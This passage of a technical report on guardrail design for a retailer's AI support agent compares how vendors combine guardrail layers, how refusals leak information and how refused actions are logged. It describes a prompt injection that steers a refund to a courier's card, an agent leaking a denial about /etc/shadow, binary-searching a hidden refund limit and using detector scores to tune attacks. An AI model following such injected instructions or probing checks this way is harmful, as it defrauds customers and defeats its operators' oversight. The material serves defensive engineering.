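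Cloud infrastructure suits this design because a provider already has a central record of its customers' machines. The retailer would have to connect the shared runtime to its order database, warehouse system and customer accounts, and repair those connections whenever a feature team changed its data. An attacker who took over the runtime would also gain access to all three. He and Yu assume that every change to the system goes through their control layer, and the retailer would have to make sure that its own changes did the same.

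Speed is a weak reason to prefer either the shared runtime or the application for a check. Dantuluri and Sundi found that the enforcement step in their design took microseconds, far less than a model call. They expect the main burden to be running the extra component. A platform team can manage a small policy engine, but the team may need to be much larger if the component also has to hold current copies of every feature's data.

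### How layers combine

Once the company, the account and the application all have rules, the retailer needs to know what happens when they differ. Products handle this in several ways:

| System | How the layers combine | Can an application tighten the rules? | Can it loosen them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | All guardrails apply, and the strictest control prevails | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Foundry | The agent's guardrail replaces the model's | Yes | Yes, unless an administrator requires minimum controls |
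| Progent | The highest-priority rule that explicitly allows or forbids a call is final | Only where no higher rule allows the call | Only where no higher rule forbids the call |
| ClawGuard | Base rules and task rules apply together, and a ban beats a permission | Yes | Only for calls that no rule bans |

In Bedrock, an organisation's guardrail, an account's guardrail and one named in the request can all apply to the same model call. AWS describes the combined effect as a union, so if the organisation's guardrail blocks a message, the support agent's team can't let it through by choosing a weaker one. This suits a company that wants to guarantee a minimum set of checks.

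Microsoft says that in Foundry an agent's guardrail "fully overrides the model's guardrail". Suppose the retailer's security team attaches a filter for violent content to a model, and the support agent's team then gives its agent a guardrail that only detects injections. The violence filter no longer applies to that agent, although it still appears in the model's settings. If the retailer wants a baseline that teams can't remove, it should use Microsoft's guardrail policies, which can mandate minimum controls.

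Less obviously, Progent's priority order can prevent an application from adding restrictions. If a company-wide policy explicitly allows every order lookup because lookups change nothing, that decision is final, and the support agent's team can't require that the order belong to the customer. The company-wide policy should therefore contain mostly bans and leave permissions to the applications. Under the procedure Shi and colleagues give, a lower layer can also allow a call that the higher one doesn't mention, which contradicts their claim that adding a lower layer never enlarges the set of allowed calls. The retailer can still rely on an explicit ban at the top staying in force.

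Zhao and colleagues divide verdicts into allowed, banned and ambiguous. If any part of a tool call is banned, ClawGuard blocks the whole call. If no part is banned but at least one is ambiguous, it prompts the user to decide. Prompting the user works for someone supervising an agent on their own computer, but the retailer would have to send the question to staff, because the customer shouldn't decide whether her own refund is allowed.

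### False positives and exceptions

A union of guardrails also combines their false positives. Suppose each of three layers wrongly flags 1% of 2,000 honest refund claims a day. Together they flag between 20 claims a day, if they all flag the same ones, and 60, if they never overlap. The total will be near 20 when the layers use the same filter at different strengths, because the strictest setting usually catches whatever the others catch, and near 60 when each layer looks for something different. AWS also charges for each enforced guardrail.

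The team can't remove a false positive by relaxing its own layer if the organisation's layer flags the same text. Suppose one of the twelve features sorts abusive e-mails so that staff can answer the serious ones. A company-wide filter for abusive language would block much of the e-mail it needs to sort.

The platform team then has to make an exception in the organisation's layer. AWS lets an administrator attach different policies to different accounts, so the sorting feature could have its own account and a guardrail without the abuse filter. Excluding the feature's model from enforcement would be worse, because it would also remove the injection and secret checks and could affect other features that use the same model.

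An exception should name one feature and one check, with an owner and an expiry date. The owner should also say what will limit the damage while the exception is in force. For example, the sorting feature could keep access only to the tool that assigns an e-mail to a queue, so that a jailbreak could missort an e-mail but not issue a refund.

Progent's treatment of policy updates is a good model for deciding who approves a change. The support agent's team could lower its refund limit from $50 to $25 on its own, because the new policy allows fewer refunds, but raising the limit to $100 would need approval from outside the team. A program can reliably check whether a new limit or list of tools is stricter than the old one. It can't do this for a trained classifier, because a newer version may catch more attacks overall and still miss some that the older one caught.

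### Forty-eight wiring points

A simple calculation seems to favour the shared runtime. If each of the retailer's twelve features has four boundaries and each team connects its own checks, there are 48 places where someone can make a mistake. If each connection has a 0.98 probability of being right and mistakes are independent, the probability that all 48 are right is 0.98^48, or about 0.38. The retailer would probably have at least one boundary without a working check.

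If all 48 boundaries instead depend on one shared component that works correctly with probability 0.98, the chance that all the checks work rises to 0.98. But a single failure, like a wrong setting on a cloud platform, removes the checks at all 48. The average number of unprotected boundaries is 0.96 either way.

Each of the twelve features also has to send its traffic through the shared gateway. If the gateway and each of the twelve connections independently have a 0.98 chance of being correct, the chance that all thirteen are correct is 0.98^13, or about 0.77. Forced egress would quickly reveal most wrong connections.

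The independence assumption is doubtful as well. If eight teams copy their checks from the same example, a mistake in that example affects all eight. The chance that everything is right will then be higher than 0.38, but failures will affect several teams at once, which removes part of the advantage of separate checks.

Testing changes the result more than the choice of architecture does. If a test before each release finds nine out of ten bad connections, the chance that each connection is right rises from 0.98 to 0.998, and the chance that all 48 are right rises to 0.91. The 0.98 is an invented figure, and nobody seems to have measured the real one.

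The 48 boundaries also differ in importance. A missing format check in the product-description feature is a nuisance, while a missing check before the support agent's refund tool can lose the retailer money every day. The retailer can enforce the $50 refund limit in both the shared runtime and the refund function. If each check fails independently with probability 0.02, both fail with probability 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500. The duplication adds almost no overhead because the check only compares two numbers.

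But the calculation counts only whether a check is connected. Even a perfectly connected gateway will approve a refund on someone else's order if it has no order records.

Saltzer and colleagues make a similar calculation for a network that loses 1 message in 100. The chance that a whole file arrives intact falls exponentially with its length, so it's worth some effort to make the network more reliable. They add that the network doesn't need to be perfect, because the application still has to check the finished file. Similarly, the retailer can accept a shared runtime that misses some injections if the refund function still compares the cards.

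### The support agent's checks

The rule divides the support agent's checks as shown below. "Hold" means that the harness keeps the request, retries the check, and passes the request to staff if the check still fails.

| Check | Place | Owner | If the check itself fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak screening | Shared runtime, before the model call | Platform team | Continue, but staff approve any refund in that run |
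| Injection screening of tool results | Shared runtime, after the tool returns | Platform team; the support agent's team decides what follows a flag | Continue, but staff approve any refund in that run |
| Secret detection | Shared runtime, on tool arguments, tool results and the final answer | Security team | Hold |
| Tool allow-list | Shared runtime, before the tool call | Support agent's team proposes; platform team approves additions | Refuse the call |
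| Staff approval for refunds above $50 | Shared runtime and refund function, using one stored limit | Support agent's team sets the limit; platform team runs the shared check | Hold |
| Right card, total refunded and duplicates | Refund function | Support agent's team | Hold |
| Ownership of the order | Order service and refund function | Order service's team and support agent's team | Refuse the lookup or refund |
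| Answer format | Support agent's own code | Support agent's team | Send the answer as plain text |

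## What should a refusal tell the caller, and what should its record keep?

Suppose the support agent requests a $38 refund to the courier's card and the refund function refuses. The harness still has to return a result to the model, and the customer is waiting for an answer. Months later, staff may have to explain the decision to her or to an auditor.

### Halting, rejecting, redacting or asking

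A check that finds something wrong can halt the run, reject one tool call and let the agent continue, remove the offending text, or refer the decision to a person.

OpenAI's Guardrails library works with its Agents SDK. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the library by default rejects only the tool call or tool result that broke a rule. The agent continues and can explain the problem to the user. If the developer sets `block_on_tool_violations` to `True`, the library raises an exception that halts the run immediately.

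The default works well for the kettle claim, because the agent can then request a refund to the card on file. But the hidden line is still in the context, and the agent may follow it in a way no rule covers, such as telling the customer to send her card details to the courier. The retailer could reject the first forbidden refund, remove Monday's e-mail from the context, and halt the run only if the agent requests another.

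Halting raises an exception, which the application needs code to handle. Without that code, the customer will probably get an error page. The handler also has to show staff which tool calls had already run, because an exception doesn't undo them.

Redaction works when a detector can mark exactly which characters to remove, as with a card number. OpenAI's library can mask personal data this way before a model call. Injections are harder to remove because a classifier usually scores a whole text, and the attacker may have spread the instruction over several sentences. Some products also don't return the redacted text. When Model Armor screens traffic on Google's agent platform, its data protection filter may mask sensitive data, but Google Cloud says the platform never receives the masked version. In blocking mode, Model Armor blocks the whole request.

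Asking a person is the slowest response and suits large or ambiguous refunds. For agents that do security testing, OpenAI advises developers to refuse the action if the reviewer doesn't answer in time, and to record the action's outcome as well as the decision. The retailer should do the same for refunds, since the payment company may decline a refund that staff have approved.

### How a denial leaks information

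A refusal can reveal information to an attacker even when the action is blocked. *Causality Laundering* gives the example of an injected instruction that makes an agent request `/etc/shadow`, where Linux keeps password data. A policy correctly blocks the request. But if the error is "permission denied" and not "file not found", the agent can infer that the file exists and follow a further injected instruction to e-mail that fact to the attacker. A control that tracks copied data would not catch the e-mail, because it contains nothing copied from the file.

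The support agent could leak information about orders in the same way. If it says "That order belongs to someone else" when a customer asks about a stranger's order, but "There is no such order" when the order doesn't exist, the customer can tell which orders exist. The agent can avoid this by answering "I can't find that order on your account" in both cases.

An attacker can also combine many small leaks. Suppose the retailer keeps its staff approval limit secret, and the limit is a whole number of dollars from $1 to $128. Each refund request reveals only whether that amount needs approval. The attacker can find the limit in seven requests by testing the middle of the remaining range each time, since 2^7 = 128. Vague wording therefore can't hide a limit for long. The retailer should assume that fraudsters know its $50 limit, and should restrict how many refused requests an account can make.

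In a third variant in *Causality Laundering*, the agent disguises the leak with a harmless step. It might use a calculator tool to turn the denial into a number, then include that number in a message.

The paper's defence records every denied call, links it to the next tool call, and refuses that call too. In a scripted test, this stopped an e-mail about the password file that a simpler version of the same monitor let through. The evaluation covers three hand-written scenarios with no live model and doesn't measure how often the defence blocks legitimate work.

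That would be a serious problem for the support agent. After the refund function refuses the courier's card, the right next step is a refund to the card on file, but this defence would refuse that refund because it follows a denial. The second refusal counts as a new denied action, so the algorithm as written appears to block every later call too. The paper acknowledges false positives, and that the defence can miss a leak that the attacker delays by several steps. The retailer would do better to control what its refusal messages contain.

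However, if the gate hid every reason, the agent might repeat the same request or give up on a valid claim. The customer in *LedgerAgent* got his gift card refund because the gate returned its reason to the model.

How much a refusal reveals should depend on the type of check. An attacker who knows that refunds go only to the original card still can't change which card that is. ScopeGate's fixed rules held even when Mellafe Zuvic gave an attacking model the reason for each refusal. A detector's score is more dangerous to reveal, because an attacker can use it to see whether the latest wording came closer to passing. Nasr and colleagues' automated search against detectors relied on that feedback.

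### Messages for the agent and the customer

The model may repeat anything in its context, so the retailer should send the agent only what the customer may know. Within that limit, the refusal should help the agent choose a permitted next step.

| What happened | Returned to the agent | Told to the customer | Kept only in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund requested to the courier's card | "Not issued. Refunds go to the original payment method." | That the refund has gone to her own card, once it has | The requested card, where it came from, the rule's version |
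| Detector flags Monday's e-mail | "One message is unavailable. Continue without it." | Nothing, if the claim can go ahead; otherwise that a colleague will look at it | The e-mail's location, the detector, its score and threshold |
| Request for a stranger's order | "No such order on this account." | The same | Whether the order exists |
| The card check is down | "Refund pending. Do not retry." | That the retailer is still processing the refund | The error and the times of each retry |

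Developers can easily reveal too much by forwarding a vendor's message unchanged. Google Cloud's sample response for a blocked prompt attributes the block to a floor setting and lists the filters the prompt violated, including those for harassment and prompt injection. These details help the developer, but an attacker who saw them would know which filter to work on next.

The message to the customer also shouldn't accuse her of anything, since most flagged customers are honest. A short random reference number would let her ask about the decision and let staff find its record.

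### The refusal-events draft

Two Internet-Drafts deal with refusals. An Internet-Draft is a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Drafts expire after six months. Each of these two has a single author, and the IETF has endorsed neither.

*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026, version 04, dated 24 October) defines a format for recording when an AI system refuses to generate content. In SCITT, an architecture the IETF published in June 2026, an organisation signs a statement and registers it with a transparency service, which adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a receipt.

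An incident in January 2026 motivated Kamimura's draft. According to the draft, the AI system Grok generated millions of harmful images while its provider claimed its moderation was working, and outsiders could not check the claim.

Under the draft, the system writes an ATTEMPT when a request arrives, before any safety evaluation begins. It later writes exactly one outcome for that attempt. The outcome is DENY if the system refused, GENERATE if it produced the content, and ERROR if it failed. Every event has a type, a unique identifier, a time and the identity of the system that created it, along with these fields:

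| Event | Also required | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| ATTEMPT | Hash of the prompt, type of input | Session, pseudonym for the user, model, policy |
| DENY | Identifier of the attempt | Risk category, score, reason, whether a person was involved |
| GENERATE | Identifier of the attempt | Hash of the output |
| ERROR | Identifier of the attempt | Error code, error message |

A valid DENY can therefore leave out the reason for the refusal.

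A system that logs requests only after evaluating them could leave out the embarrassing ones. If it registers each attempt first, an auditor will notice when an outcome is missing. Version 04 of the draft claims only that registering attempts first makes some selective logging detectable, which is more accurate than the previous version's claim that it "prevents" selective logging.

A check that fails to complete is an ERROR because it has made no decision about the request. Suppose the retailer's detector refuses 310 requests in a day and an outage stops another 1,000. If the system logged all 1,310 as denials, the outage would look like a surge in blocked attacks.

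The opposite mistake is to log a pass when a check didn't finish. If the system fails open, the outcome is GENERATE, the same as for a request that the check approved. By default, OpenAI's Guardrails library returns `tripwire_triggered=False` when a guardrail can't run, the same result as for clean text. A developer can set `raise_guardrail_errors` to `True` to get an exception instead. Kamimura's format allows extra fields, so the retailer could add one that records whether each check finished.

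The draft covers requests for content, not tool calls. In the kettle run, one chat message leads to three tool calls, and a single outcome couldn't show that two lookups ran and a refund didn't. The retailer should record a separate attempt for each tool call. It also needs a separate outcome for a payment request that times out, because staff could take ERROR to mean that no money moved.

### Twelve missing outcomes

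Kamimura calls the draft's main test the completeness invariant. Every registered attempt must have exactly one outcome, so the totals must satisfy:

attempts = denials + generations + errors

Suppose the log contains 10,000 attempts, 9,640 generations, 310 denials and 38 errors. The outcomes add up to 9,988, so 12 attempts are unexplained.

Some of these requests may still be in progress. If staff are deciding on seven of them, five remain to investigate. The harness may have crashed before recording the outcomes of those five, or someone may have withheld them. The draft recommends documenting how long outcomes normally take, and the retailer could raise an alert when an attempt goes longer than that without one.

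The auditor has to match identifiers as well as totals. A difference of 12 could also mean that 15 attempts have no outcome and three other attempts have two outcomes each. In another log, missing and duplicate outcomes could cancel out and leave the totals equal.

Even a perfect match can't show that the log is complete. If a refund goes out through code that never writes an attempt, the totals don't change. Someone could also delete an attempt and its outcome, which in the example would leave 9,999 attempts and 9,987 outcomes, still with 12 unexplained. The transparency service's log should reveal the deletion if the system had already registered both events there, but not if the system and the service were working together. The retailer needs an independent record, such as the payment company's statement, to find refunds that the system never logged.

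The invariant also can't show that a refusal was correct. A system that refused every honest customer and logged each refusal would satisfy it.

Kamimura knows of no outside implementation and reports that no regulator, court or auditor has yet accepted a package of these records as evidence. A retailer that only wants to find gaps in its own logs can use the idea without the signatures or the transparency service. It needs a table of attempts, a table of outcomes and a nightly query.

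### Signed results of test attacks

Sabey (2026), in *Refusal Transparency*, proposes a way to prove that a system refuses particular attacks. The operator runs a published set of test attacks against its own system and signs the results in a document called a Refusal Digest. The July 2026 version requires the following for each attack:

- a description of the attack and the check that should stop it
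- the outcome, either `refused` or `unexpected_pass`
- for a refusal, the exact error that the system returned
- the types of event that a successful attack would have recorded
- the complete event log of the attempt

Anyone with the operator's public key can verify the document offline. For an unauthorised refund, the verifier might confirm that the log contains the request but no `RefundIssued` event.

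A dishonest operator could run the attacks once and publish the same log every week. To prevent this, each run has its own seed, a 32-byte value from which the operator must derive identifiers in the log. A verifier repeats the derivation, so an old log won't match a new seed.

A digest that accurately records a failed check can still have a valid signature, so a buyer must also compare the number of refusals with the number of attacks to see whether the system stopped every attack.

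Sabey acknowledges the format's limits. The operator attests to its own tests, and a digest covers only the attacks it contains and the time of that run. The digest also doesn't establish which version of the software the operator tested.

Each attack runs on a fresh, isolated copy of the system, so a digest wouldn't show that the retailer's live refund function bypasses the gateway. The readiness test can detect this because it follows the same route as a real refund. Digests would be more useful when the retailer is choosing a gateway and wants evidence that it refuses what the vendor says it does.

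### A complete record of one refused refund

Neither format has enough detail to explain why the support agent's refund failed. A record for an agent should also include:

- the boundary where the check ran
- the tool and its arguments
- the source of the suspect text
- the version of the detector and of the policy
- the score and the threshold at the time
- whether the check was blocking or in inspect-only mode
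- whether anything had already executed
- an identifier that links the runtime's records to the application's

For every allowed or denied call, the monitor in *Causality Laundering* stores the tool, the arguments, the decision, the reason and the result from each layer of checks. Each entry also contains a hash of the previous one, so anyone who verifies the chain can detect later changes.

In the hypothetical record below, the courier's hidden line got past the mailbox detector. The gateway then allowed the refund because $38 is below the $50 limit, but the refund function refused it because the card didn't match the order.

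```json
{
  "attempt_id": "5519-3",
  "trace_id": "c41f09e27ab3",
  "reference": "KQ7-M2X",
  "attempted_at": "2026-10-14T14:03:07.412Z",
  "decided_at": "2026-10-14T14:03:07.431Z",
  "application": "support-agent 4.8.1",
  "acting_for": "customer-77c0",
  "boundary": "before_tool_call",
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {
    "order": "KT-20418",
    "amount_usd": 38.00,
    "card": "token-9f3a"
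  },
  "suspect_source": {
    "argument": "card",
    "first_seen_in": "search_mailbox, message 88213"
  },
  "checks": [
    {
      "name": "injection_screen",
      "place": "gateway",
      "boundary": "after_tool_return",
      "version": "detector 4, policy 31",
      "score": 0.62,
      "threshold": 0.80,
      "mode": "blocking",
      "finished": true,
      "verdict": "allow"
    },
    {
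      "name": "refund_limit",
      "place": "gateway",
      "boundary": "before_tool_call",
      "version": "policy 31",
      "limit_usd": 50,
      "mode": "blocking",
      "finished": true,
      "verdict": "allow"
    },
    {
      "name": "card_matches_order",
      "place": "refund_function",
      "boundary": "before_tool_call",
      "version": "refund rules 17",
      "mode": "blocking",
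      "finished": true,
      "verdict": "refuse"
    }
  ],
  "outcome": "DENY",
  "executed": {
    "this_call": false,
    "earlier_in_run": ["search_mailbox", "look_up_order"]
  },
  "returned_to_agent": "Not issued. Refunds go to the original payment method.",
  "text_copy": {
    "location": "restricted store",
    "sha256": "b81e0c5d...",
    "delete_after": "2027-04-14"
  }
}
```

The gateway's log would show only two checks that allowed the run to continue, so someone who read only that log might conclude that the refund went out. They can use the shared `trace_id` to find the refund function's entry. *0033 Observability*, a proposal from the Kubernetes project Kube Agentic Networking, links records in the same way. Its example of a denied request has the same trace identifier in the authorisation result and the audit entry.

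The harness can fill in `suspect_source` by searching earlier tool results for the requested card number. This won't always work, because an attacker could spell the number out in words or split it between two e-mails. If the search finds nothing, the field should be "unknown", so that nobody assumes the customer supplied the card.

The score and threshold show that the mailbox detector was fairly close to flagging the e-mail. A threshold of 0.60 would have caught it but might also have flagged hundreds of legitimate e-mails. To estimate how many, the retailer needs the scores of e-mails that passed, so it should log those too.

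The record also keeps a check's verdict separate from what happened to the refund, because the two can differ in inspect-only mode or when a parallel check finishes too late. So `this_call` should reflect the payment company's response, not the verdict.

### Storing the prompt or its hash

Kamimura's draft requires a hash of the prompt and forbids storing the prompt itself, so that the log doesn't become a collection of harmful content. A hash is a short value calculated from a text; the same text always gives the same hash, but nobody can work out the text from the hash. The rule makes sense for an image generator that refuses requests for child abuse material, but a retailer needs some of the original text.

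Staff have to read what a customer wrote to review her appeal, and the platform team has to read some of the flagged courier notices to learn why the detector flags them. A hash can't help with either task. Hashes also can't be used to group similar attacks, such as rewordings of the same e-mail, because changing a single character produces a completely different hash.

A hash is more useful when the original exists somewhere else. Monday's e-mail is still in the mailbox, so the record could hold its message number and its hash. Staff could then open the e-mail and use the hash to check that it hadn't changed since the refusal. But this fails if someone deletes the e-mail, so the sample record points to a separate copy.

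Keeping copies of flagged text means storing more personal data, most of it from people who did nothing wrong. In the earlier example of 100,000 checks a day, 91% of the stored texts would be honest messages, many with names, addresses and complaints about purchases.

Hashes don't fully solve the privacy problem either, because an attacker can guess likely texts, hash each one and look for a match. Card numbers are especially easy to guess because the first digits identify the bank and the last four appear on receipts. If an attacker knows the first six and last four digits of a 16-digit number, the remaining six have a million possible combinations, which the number's built-in check digit reduces to 100,000. A laptop can hash them all in under a second. A short message such as "Where is my parcel?" is also easy to guess, though a long personal e-mail isn't.

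Kamimura suggests access controls, rate limits and time-limited retention to protect against guessing. Rate limits don't help once someone has copied the whole log. The retailer could use a keyed hash, which mixes a secret key into the calculation, so guessing doesn't work without the key. But an outside auditor would then need the key to confirm that a text matches its hash.

It's safer to store neither a card number nor its hash. The sample record uses a random token instead, and only the payment system can look up the card it stands for.

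The draft's suggested retention periods are at least six months for a voluntary deployment, two years where regulations require records, and five years for the highest assurance. These periods are hard to reconcile with the draft's advice to limit retention as a defence against guessing. The retailer can reduce the conflict by deleting the text sooner than the rest of the record. It might keep the text for six months, long enough for most complaints, and the scores, versions and decisions for two years.

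Backups make deletion harder. Kamimura recommends supporting crypto-shredding, which means encrypting the data and destroying the key when the data is due for deletion. If each customer's text has its own key, the retailer can make every copy of one customer's text unreadable without searching its backups.

Staff who handle complaints need the text and the reason for the refusal, but not the detector's thresholds. The platform team needs the thresholds and a sample of the texts, usually without names. The retailer should also be careful about using a language model to summarise refusal records, because the stored text includes the courier's hidden line, which could affect that model too. A model that reads these records should have no execution tools.

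### Standards and the law

Control AU-3 in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, requires audit records to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and who or what was involved. An optional enhancement limits the personal information in the records. The sample record meets the basic requirements, but so would a much shorter one without a score, threshold or policy version, because AU-3 applies to any kind of system. The control is mandatory for US federal systems, and a retailer can adopt it voluntarily.

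Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers of these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

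An agent that refunds kettles is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, though a feature that ranked job applicants would be. Kamimura warns that following the draft's recommendations for regulated systems doesn't by itself establish compliance with any regulation. The retailer has to follow data protection law when it stores customers' messages, whether or not the Act requires logs.

### Logging formats and vendors' fields

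OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring software. Its traces are made up of spans, each recording one operation, such as a model call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* standardizes field names for the agent, its version, the conversation and the type of error. The conventions were still in development in an April 2026 copy. The listed operations include running a tool and invoking an agent, but not running a guardrail.

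The project has since moved these conventions to their own repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*. TrueFoundry reports that the current conventions include a standard event for evaluation results. That event might hold a guardrail's verdict, but it wouldn't necessarily record whether a refund had executed.

Vendors have defined their own guardrail spans. Microsoft recommends placing a guardrail's span under the span of the operation it protects, so a reader can tell which tool call the decision was about. The span holds the decision and an optional reason. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* adds the policy's name and version, plus a risk category, severity and score. These fields cover much of the sample record.

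Microsoft's example code sets the decision to "allow" before the guardrail runs and changes it to "deny" afterwards. If the guardrail crashes in between, the span might still show "allow", so a developer who copies this code should test that case.

Mend, which sells application security software, records the guardrail's action, whether enforcement was on and whether the guardrail itself failed in separate fields. It marks a span as an error only if the guardrail failed, because a block means the check worked. Other formats label denials differently. In Kube Agentic Networking's example, one denied request has the outcome "success" in the authorisation result and "failure" in the audit entry. Both labels make sense, since the rule worked and the request failed, but counting failures across the two would give a misleading total. The retailer should count refusals by the decision field.

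OpenTelemetry, Microsoft and Mend all leave message text out of their records unless the developer turns on text capture. OpenTelemetry warns that chat history is likely to contain personal data. If the retailer captures text in its monitoring system, every engineer with access to the traces may be able to read customers' e-mails, so it is safer to keep the text in a separate store with restricted access.

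Cloud guardrails return less information than the sample record needs. In Amazon Bedrock's Converse interface, a blocked call returns the stop reason `guardrail_intervened`, and an optional trace shows which policies matched. Google Cloud's sample response for a Model Armor block includes a time, a response identifier and a message naming the filters. That response also gives the version of the Gemini model, but not the filter's version, score or threshold.

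Neither service can report whether a refund had already gone out through the retailer's own code, so the harness has to add that itself. It should also copy the policy version and threshold into the record at the time of the refusal, because an administrator may change them before a customer appeals.
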